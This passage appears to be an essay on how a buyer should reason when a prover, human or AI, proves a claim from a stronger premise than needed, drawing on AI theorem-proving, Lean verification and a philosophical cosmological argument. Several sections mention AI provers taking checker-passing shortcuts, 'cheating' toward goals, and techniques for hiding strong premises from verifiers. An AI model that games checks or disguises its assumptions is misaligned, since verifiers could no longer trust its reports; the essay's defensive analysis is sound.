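So t was 1 for these problems. To estimate how much a failure should change the buyer's starting probability of 0.6, suppose that 60% of the 4,000 problems, or 2,400, have a solution that a model could in principle find. The model succeeded on at most 372 of those 2,400, so f was at most 0.155. Of the 3,628 problems on which it failed, 2,028 have a solution, or 56%. A failed run therefore lowers the probability only from 0.60 to 0.56. If the model had used an extra conjecture to prove one of these problems, readers could have been sure that it had tried and failed to do without the conjecture, but they would have had almost no reason to think the conjecture necessary.

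An estimate of f also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis but not the full Riemann hypothesis, and this was one of the few results for which the company used more than the standard single prompt. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the full hypothesis.

Sometimes an AI system fails to prove a theorem that has a known proof. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave the proving system Aristotle a problem from the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad. A grasshopper has to make n jumps of different given lengths, in any order, without landing on any of n − 1 forbidden points, and its final landing point is not one of them. After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four preliminary lemmas but not the theorem. It had written the theorem with a slightly weaker premise than the original,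 allowing any number of forbidden points below n. That version is also true, because we can add forbidden points until there are n − 1, so the failure was not evidence that the premise was too weak.

People chose all these problems because they were hard. On a routine question about a control system, f could be close to 1. It would help to know what kinds of problem a model can't solve, but OpenAI has not released data on which of the 4,000 its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Willison (2026) had already noted that OpenAI did not say how many unsuccessful attempts lay behind the ten summer results.

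An AI prover can also look for a counterexample that shows W is too weak. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes a case in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He had two chatbots write an exposition of some standard theory and passed it to a team called Logos, whose tool was to formalize it. The exposition was wrong, and the tool produced an explicit counterexample, which Buzzard calls a much more powerful statement than "I don't quite follow this argument". A run that finds neither a proof from W nor a burst that breaks the system may therefore give the buyer no evidence about whether W is enough, because the failure to find a proof and the failure to find a counterexample can offset each other, as the vendor's silence and a competitor's can.

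### No reward for economy

The inference also needs a prover who prefers W. Heather Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, compared machine-written proofs of competition problems with hand-made versions in Lean. For one problem from 1987, Macbeth deduces from the equation that y² ≤ 517, then checks every whole number y from −22 to 22. For another, Macbeth clears the denominators and solves the remaining linear equation. The machine proofs took far longer routes, and much of the machine solution to a problem from 2001 was irrelevant. Macbeth attributes this to developers having trained the systems only to produce proofs, with no reward for short or good ones.

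Irrelevant steps do less harm than an unnecessary premise. A reader can check a superfluous step and move on, but S leaves them with something to doubt. The competition problems also came with fixed premises, so the examples don't show machines assuming too much. But where a system can choose what to assume, the same training wouldn't favour W over S. Once the system has a proof from S, its training doesn't encourage looking for one from W, which lowers t. If it has both proofs, it may present either, so p might be about 0.5.

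A user can change this by telling the system to try W first and use S only if that fails. The table compares the two ways of using the same system on a routine question. It also includes a research problem, with the success rate calculated from OpenAI's release. The other machine values are guesses.

| Prover | t | f | p | Probability that W yields C, after seeing S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human vendor from earlier | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
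| AI told to try W first, routine question | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.07 |
| AI told only to prove C, routine question | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| AI told to try W first, research problem | 1 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.56 |

The proof could be identical in the second and third rows, so the buyer would need to know the instruction to tell them apart.

### An assumption that saved a hundred pages

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the conjecture by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

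Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalized the counterexample in Lean, and nobody had. Less than a week later, the company Logical Intelligence told him that its system had done so. Its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announces that the company "formally verified the result". Buzzard and a colleague read the code and found that it proved only that the counterexample exists if a deep theorem of number theory is true. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and still has no short proofs. As recently as 2025, formalizing it seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard.

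Here S is the ordinary axioms plus the deep theorem, and W is the ordinary axioms alone. Number theorists had proved the theorem on paper long before, so d was practically 1 and the choice of premise could barely lower it. S was also nearly as credible as W. The length of the missing proof explains well enough why the company assumed the theorem, whether or not it tried to work from W alone.

On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. He had steered the model Sol, which generated 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Lean's mathematics library, mathlib, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. A prover who avoids a proof from W because it would be too long can therefore lose that excuse within a month.

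Others avoided the deep theorem by proving a weaker result. Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new, describes a later construction, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, that needs only number systems made by adding square roots of primes. It gives n^(1+c/log log log n) pairs. This refutes a sharper version of the conjecture, in which nothing beats the n^(1+c/log log n) pairs of Erdős's own grid by more than a larger constant c. It doesn't refute the n^(1+o(1)) version, because the exponent tends to 1 as n grows. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a Lean proof of the refutation, with a note that it "deliberately trades the power gain for elementary inputs". The deep theorem was a needlessly strong premise for refuting the sharper version alone, but it also yields the fixed ε.

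### A weaker tool and a harder proof

vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident*, notes that the AI's argument relied on a weaker form of one construction than the human write-up supplied. The mathematicians who checked the proof confirm this, in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, but their main proof needs even less.

The construction is an infinite tower of ever larger number systems in which certain primes "split", meaning they break into as many factors as possible. A quantity called the root discriminant must stay bounded throughout the tower. The AI's proof needs a finite but suitably large number of split primes, and must balance that number carefully against the root discriminant. A stronger form of the construction, already in the literature, provides infinitely many split primes and makes the balancing unnecessary, so Alon and colleagues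 call the AI's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. In their main proof, however, they follow an idea Will Sawin had after reading the AI's version, and use a single split prime many times.

The AI's use of the weaker form doesn't show that it economizes on premises. The weaker form made the proof harder without making it more credible, because all three forms are established theorems. For the same reason, if the AI had used the strongest form, nobody should have inferred that it had tried a weaker one and failed.

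### What Lean settles

Lean's kernel is a small program that checks each logical step from a theorem's premises to its conclusion. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. There are normally three, which are roughly these: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat equivalent objects as the same.

A vendor could bring S into a Lean proof as an axiom or as a hypothesis. If S is an axiom, it appears on the list of axioms. If it's a hypothesis, the theorem reads "if S, then C", and the list still shows only the usual three, so the buyer has to find S in the theorem's statement. A clean list therefore doesn't mean that the proof assumes nothing about traffic.

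In February 2026 Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI produced it without an expert's supervision. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious code. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that makes the claim provable on a technicality. Such an error would be easy to make in the unit distance problem. A note in Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a formal statement of the problem, specifies ordinary distance in the plane rather than the "sup-metric", which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. Under the sup-metric, every point on the left edge of a unit square is exactly one unit from every point on the right edge, so putting half the points on each edge gives n²/4 pairs and refutes the conjecture in one line.

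A tool called Comparator guards against both problems. Someone the verifier trusts writes a "challenge file" containing the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. It can't check whether the trusted person stated the theorem correctly. If the buyer's engineers write a challenge file with W as the only hypothesis about traffic, the system can't substitute S and must either prove the theorem from W or submit nothing.

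Sometimes a person can do the checking quickly. When Buzzard received a 1,076-line AI-written proof answering a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, it took under five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it asserted a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. Buzzard had first looked through the file for commands that might damage the computer. Compiling alone would not have been enough, because Lean also accepts a theorem whose proof is only a placeholder, as it did with the grasshopper.

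The code and the accompanying paper may also contain different proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A buyer who found S in a vendor's paper might be drawing conclusions from a premise that the checked proof never uses.

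A proof checker can't determine how probable S is or why the prover assumed it. Jason Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, suggests that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", though he allows that an axiom might stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. This is a sensible warning to strangers who send in proofs, but a poor guide to probability. The theorem that Logical Intelligence assumed barely lowered the guaranteed probability of its conclusion, while the vendor's S, which has a probability of 0.3, lowers that of C by more than half.

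### Whose interest?

A vendor wants the buyer to believe C because that makes the sale. With an AI system, up to three interests may matter, and not all of them favor W.

An AI system's aims, so far as it has any, depend on its training and instructions. If developers rewarded it for proofs that pass a checker, a proof from S would have earned the same reward as one from W, because the checker accepts both. Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that AIs given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A system told to prove C might then adopt S as a shortcut without trying W. If told to convince a sceptical buyer, the same system might behave much more like the vendor. The buyer usually doesn't see the training or the instructions.

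The developer also has an interest in a theorem with no extra premise, because it makes better publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic have turned solved problems into an unusual form of marketing, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. This interest raises p for famous problems but is unlikely to affect a proof about one customer's control system.

Finally, the vendor decides which of the system's proofs to pass on. If the system outputs a proof from W half the time when it has one, and the vendor passes on nine out of ten of those proofs, p is 0.45. The vendor's motive is as clear as before, but the vendor can't present a proof it never received.

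Machines leave a written record of their reasoning, which could show whether they tried W, but outsiders have seen little of it so far. For the October release, OpenAI published reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, as abridged summaries, and OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is also a summary. A summary can easily omit a failed attempt. Even a fuller record might not explain a choice. For example, the AI built its tower from number systems whose degrees are powers of 3, although powers of 2 would have been slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues looked for the reason and found only a line about possible "nuisances" with powers of 2.

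## How can a prover hide a strong premise, and how can a verifier test the inference?

A vendor who expects the buyer to be suspicious of S can try to make S look weak enough that the buyer never asks about W. With the earlier figures, a buyer who recognizes S puts P(C) at 0.644, while one who mistakes the proof for a proof from W puts it at 0.84.

### Making a strong premise look weak

A prover can hide a strong premise by splitting it into weaker ones. Suppose the requests come from five devices. S then amounts to fifteen smaller claims: each device leaves at least a second between its own requests, and each of the ten pairs of devices never sends requests within a second of each other. If each claim has a probability of about 0.92 and they are independent, the probability that all fifteen hold is about 0.3, the same as before. A buyer who considers them one at a time may find nothing to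 object to. The buyer can check them together by adding their uncertainties, following Edgington's rule. Fifteen uncertainties of 0.08 add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so unless the buyer knows how the claims are related, the proof guarantees nothing about C.

A vendor can also put the premise in a definition. The theorem might read "the system misses no deadline under admissible traffic", and a definition forty pages earlier might say that traffic is admissible only if requests are at least a second apart. No premise about traffic appears in the theorem or would appear in Lean's list of axioms. But to conclude C from this theorem, the buyer must assume that next month's traffic will be admissible, which is S. Or the vendor might define a "request" as a message that arrives at least a second after the previous one, and call any other message a "retry", which has no deadline. S is then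 true by definition, but the theorem no longer covers the messages the buyer was worried about. The buyer can detect both problems by replacing every defined term with its definition and rereading the theorem, which is tedious but reliable.

That remedy fails when every word has its ordinary meaning and the strength comes from how the words combine. For example, the premise "over any interval, however short, requests arrive at an average rate of at most ten a second" implies that no requests arrive at all, because a single request in a twentieth of a second is an average of twenty a second. The premise looks like a careful statement of W, but it is stronger than S, and C follows from it trivially. To notice this, the buyer has to try the premise on an extreme case, here a very short interval. Claims about "any" or "every" are worth testing this way because people tend to judge them by typical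 cases.

### A weak principle that entails a strong one

Philosophers have long disputed a premise of this kind. A cosmological argument starts from the existence of the universe and concludes that something, usually God, explains it. Such arguments traditionally rely on the principle of sufficient reason, which in its strong version says that every true proposition has an explanation. Gale and Pruss (1999), in *A New Cosmological Argument*, thought that asking atheists to accept this would be an imposition. They used a weak version, which they attributed to the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus and which says that for every true proposition, it is possible that it has an explanation.

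Their argument applies the weak principle to the conjunction of every truth that could have been false. By the weak principle, there is a possible world (a complete way things could have been) in which this conjunction is true and has an explanation. But the conjunction settles every question that could have gone either way, so it is true only in the actual world. It therefore has an explanation in the actual world. Gale and Pruss then argue that laws of nature cannot supply this explanation, because the laws could have been otherwise and would have to explain themselves. They argue that the action of a being that might not have existed cannot supply it either, because that action cannot explain the being's own existence. They conclude that the explanation is the free action of a being that exists necessarily.

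Oppy (2000), in *On ‘A New Cosmological Argument’*, objected that the weak principle entails the strong one. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose some truth q has no explanation.
2. Then the conjunction "q, and q has no explanation" is true.
3. By the weak principle, there is a possible world in which this conjunction has an explanation.
4. Only truths have explanations, so the conjunction is true in that world, and q has no explanation there.
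5. If a conjunction has an explanation, so does each of its parts. So q does have an explanation there.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no truth lacks an explanation.

The logician Lloyd Humberstone pointed out to Oppy that this is an instance of a general argument by Frederic Fitch. Fitch's argument is better known in a version about knowledge, in which the modest-sounding claim that every truth could be known implies that for each truth there is somebody who knows it.

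The strong principle entails the weak one, since whatever has an explanation could have one. So if steps 4 and 5 are right, the two principles are equivalent, and no consistent reader can find one more credible than the other. Davey and Clifton (2001), in *Insufficient reason in the 'new cosmological argument'*, also objected to the weak principle. They argued that the proof applies it where nobody can justify it and that our intuitions about what is possible do not support it. We can easily imagine an explanation for a fire or a war, but it is much less clear what could explain "q, and q has no explanation".

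Gale and Pruss (2002), in *A response to Oppy, and to Davey and Clifton*, accepted the entailment but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the weak principle remains plausible, so the fact that it entails the strong principle is a reason to believe the strong one. Suppose a reader had given the weak principle a probability of 0.8 and the strong one 0.3. The derivation shows that the two probabilities must be equal, but whether the reader should raise one or lower the other depends on which original opinion had better grounds. Oppy thinks that people who accepted the weak principle had not fully understood it, and that whatever made it attractive supports only the claim that most truths could have an explanation. He seems right if the reader arrived at 0.8 by thinking of fires and wars. Even if Gale and Pruss's reply succeeds, it gives up an advantage they claimed in 1999, that their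 weaker premise ran less risk of being false.

They had also foreseen that some atheists would accept the weak principle at first and reject it after seeing what it implied, and said this would look dogmatic. But they thought atheists were entitled to reject another argument's premise, that it is possible that God exists necessarily. In the modal logic S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so God's existence follows at once. They said the weak principle was different because God's existence does not follow from it immediately. Oppy replied that this difference is unimportant, and compared premises "which are hard to understand, which have superficial appeal" to spoof proofs that 1 = 2 whose errors only a trained mathematician can find. The number of steps between a premise and its surprising consequence affects how soon a reader notices the consequence, but not how probable the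 premise is.

Step 5 is open to doubt. Guigon (2011), in *Merely possible explanation*, imagines a speaker at a conference who puts a glass on a table where the organizer has already put a bottle. The speaker's action explains why there is a bottle and a glass on the table, but not why there is a bottle. The bottle still has its own explanation, so Guigon replaces it with a truth that seems to need none, "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". Putting down the glass is enough to explain the conjunction of this truth with "there is a glass on the table", so a conjunction can have an explanation even if one of its parts has none. If Guigon is right, the weak principle really is weaker. But Guigon adds in a note that the same reasoning damages the rest of the cosmological argument, where Gale and Pruss ruled out the laws of nature on the grounds that whatever explains the enormous conjunction must explain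 every part of it, including itself.

Blado (2024), in *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation*, doubts a related principle, that whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts. One argument for it assumes that if A explains B and B explains C, then A explains C. Blado's counterexample is a ruby-red mug that somebody paints scarlet. The painting explains why the mug is scarlet, and its being scarlet explains why it is red, but the painting does not explain why it is red, because it was red already. This need not undermine Oppy's derivation, because step 5 requires only that each part have some explanation or other, and the mug's redness had one before anybody painted it. Guigon's example is a more serious threat to step 5.

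Gale and Pruss need not have meant to disguise anything. They stated both principles side by side, and in their notes they thank Oppy for comments on how they had formulated the weak one. Oppy thanks both of them and reports that Pruss suggested a more direct derivation of the strong principle from the weak one. A premise that looks weak can mislead the prover as well as the reader, so a buyer who finds that a vendor's modest premise is really S has learned little about the vendor's honesty. A vendor that believed it had proved C from a weak premise would also have had no reason to try a weaker one, so t could be low.

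### Why a complete model of the prover is out of reach

Once the buyer has recognized S, the update formula requires an estimate of how likely the vendor was to present S if W yields C. Read the Sequences describes a similar problem with a clever arguer whom somebody has hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but need not say everything. The usual advice is to update on the fact that the arguer chose to mention the blue stamp on the box, and not just on the stamp. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that a Bayesian listener can't always follow this advice, even if the speaker is honest and follows a simple rule. The argument makes three assumptions about the listener:

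- The listener gives some probability, however small, to the speaker's working through any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- The listener is certain that whatever the speaker says is true, though the speaker may leave things out.
- The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

The last assumption is much weaker than perfect logic. Yet no computer program can calculate the probabilities of a listener who meets all three.

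To see why, suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of ordinary arithmetic. The listener gave this list some probability at the start, perhaps one in a billion. With each statement, the listener can discard every list that would have continued differently. The initial probability of the statements made so far falls towards that of the whole list, so the ratio of the two, which is the listener's current confidence in the list, approaches 1. Eventually the listener is 90% sure that the speaker will state exactly the theorems. From then on, the listener must give every theorem a probability of at least 0.9, because the speaker will probably state it and states only truths. If arithmetic refutes a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the statement's probability can be at most 0.1.

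A program that calculated these probabilities could therefore separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

The speaker's rule in this example is so simple that the listener could predict every next statement, but the listener can't work out in general whether a particular statement will ever appear. Fully interpreting a speaker's choice of what to say requires knowing what else the speaker would have said, now or later.

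Honesty is the easiest of the three assumptions for the buyer to accept, because the engineers check the proof. The update formula avoids Demski's problem by dropping the first assumption. It includes only a few things a vendor might do, such as never trying W or withholding a proof, so a buyer can calculate it by hand. But the vendor may have had a reason that is not on the list, and no computable extension of the list would cover every possible reason. A buyer should therefore treat t, f and p as rough frequencies and keep some probability for reasons nobody has thought of, as the analysts did in the search for Flight 447. If the buyer gives a probability of 0.2 that the vendor chose S for an unknown reason unrelated to whether W yields C, q falls from 0.648 to 0.518. Seeing S then lowers the probability that W yields C from 0.60 to 0.42 instead of 0.35.

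### Testing whether the weaker premise is enough

A buyer can also look for evidence that depends less on the vendor's motives. The table gives the effect of several findings, starting from the buyer's position after seeing S.

| What the buyer finds | Probability that W yields C | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.346 | 0.644 |
| A proof of C from W | 1 | 0.84 |
| A case where W holds and C fails | 0 | 0.54 |
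| A record showing that the vendor tried W and failed | 0.231 | 0.609 |
| A record showing that the vendor never tried W | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A second, independent search for a proof from W fails | 0.209 | 0.603 |
| The same, but both searchers share a blind spot | 0.278 | 0.623 |

A proof from W ends the suspicion, whoever finds it, and whether the vendor tried for a year and failed or had the proof all along and hid it. The buyer only has to check the proof and make sure that no premise stronger than W is hidden in it.

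A case where W holds and C fails proves that W does not imply C. To confirm such a case, the engineers must check that the traffic pattern satisfies W and that the real system, not just a simulation, would be late.

C may still be true, and P(C) now depends on how common such patterns are. The figure of 0.54 assumes that the system would cope in 40% of the months in which W holds and S does not. If the pattern is so rare that the system would cope in 99% of those months, P(C) is 0.835, almost as high as after a proof. If ordinary bursts cause trouble, so that the system would cope in only 20% of them, P(C) is 0.44. The case also doesn't rule out every premise weaker than S. A burst of eight requests shows that "at most ten a second" is not enough, but "at most six a second" may still be enough.

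If nobody finds a proof or a counterexample, a record of the vendor's attempts can still separate "tried and failed" from "never tried". The record is most useful if it shows how hard the vendor tried. The table assumes that a vendor who tries has a 0.8 chance of finding a proof if one exists. If the record shows one afternoon's work, which might have perhaps a 0.2 chance of finding that proof, the probability that W yields C is 0.55 rather than 0.231. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the vendor keeps the record and can leave attempts out. The buyer can trust "never tried" only if somebody else keeps the record or the vendor could not have worked without leaving traces.

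### Searching again

The buyer can also pay somebody else to look for a proof from W. Suppose this searcher would succeed half the time if W yields C, regardless of why the vendor presented S. Of the 6,112 vendors who present S, W yields C for 2,112. The search succeeds for 1,056 of these and fails for the other 1,056, and it also fails for all 4,000 vendors for whom W does not yield C. The search therefore fails for 5,056 vendors in total, and W yields C for 20.9% of them. A failed search lowers P(C) by only four percentage points. The search had about a 17% chance of succeeding, and success would have raised P(C) by nearly 20 points, so the average over both results is still 0.644.

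The two searchers may miss the same proofs, perhaps because they trained in the same methods or used the same AI model. Suppose the vendor could find four out of five proofs that exist, and the second searcher can't find any of the others. To succeed half the time overall, the second searcher must find 62.5% of the proofs that the vendor could have found. Of the 2,112 vendors, 1,080 tried W and failed, so the second searcher can't find their proofs. The same is true of 120 of the 600 proofs that vendors never looked for. The search fails for all 1,200 of these, and for 342 of the remaining 912. W therefore yields C for 1,542 of the 5,542 vendors who remain, or 27.8%.

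A shared blind spot matters even more if the buyer already knows that the vendor tried W and failed. A failure by an independent second searcher would then lower the probability that W yields C from 0.231 to 0.130. With the shared blind spot, the probability would stay at 0.231 and the buyer would gain nothing by paying for the second search, because the second searcher could succeed only where the vendor would have.

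The buyer should therefore choose a second searcher who works differently from the vendor, even if that searcher is somewhat less skilled. If the vendor reasons about queues by hand, the second searcher might use software that explores every possible state of the system. Someone looking for a counterexample is also less likely to get stuck at the same point. To look for a shared blind spot, the buyer could take problems that one searcher failed to solve and check how often the other solved them. Counting past successes wouldn't reveal one, because both searchers could have good records on the same kinds of problem.

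### Agreeing on the attempts in advance

Before work starts, the buyer and vendor could agree that the vendor will try "at most ten requests a second", then "at most six", then "at most three", and assume S only if all of them fail. The vendor must report the result of each attempt. This sets t and p to 1 for the premises on the list, so a proof from S now means that the vendor tried W and failed, not that it overlooked W or withheld a proof.

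The agreement doesn't determine f, because the buyer can specify what the vendor will try but not how hard it will try. Vendors may do the minimum, since a search that the buyer can see doesn't change P(C) on average, so the buyer may have to pay for the work. The buyer should also write the list of premises, because a vendor who has already experimented in private could propose ones it knows it can handle.

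No list of intermediate premises can be complete. *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions* (Miller 2019) gives a recipe for constructing a premise strictly between a stronger and a weaker one. It works unless the stronger premise excludes just one completely specified possibility that the weaker one allows. For S and W, it produces premises like "either no two requests arrive within a second of each other, or at most ten arrive per second and none arrive on a Sunday". That premise is too contrived to be worth trying, but because such premises exist, a vendor who fails with every premise on the list has not shown that C needs S. The buyer should list the premises that would be noticeably easier to believe than S. Where a premise is a matter of degree, the vendor could instead report how far it can be weakened before the proof fails, as economists do with breakdown frontiers.

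### Asking why

The easiest test is to ask the vendor why it used S, but a vendor who tried W and failed can give the same answer as one who never tried. Suppose every vendor who never tried W says so, half of those who tried and failed also say they never tried, and those withholding a proof give some other reason. Of the 3,340 vendors who say they never tried, W yields C for 1,140, or 34%. The buyer's estimate was already 34.6%, so the answer is useless. If only one in ten of the vendors who failed said they never tried, the figure would be 48%, and the answer would be useful. An admission of failure is more believable, because a vendor gains nothing by inventing one. It puts the buyer's estimate at 23.1%, as a reliable record would.

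Asking the vendor is more useful when the answer leads to something the buyer can check. If the vendor says the proof from W is too long to present, the buyer can ask for it anyway. If the vendor says nobody thought of W, the buyer can ask it to try W now. If the vendor says S also rules out overheating, the engineers can ask for that proof and check it. Even if that proof is valid, the vendor may still have tried to prove C from W and failed.
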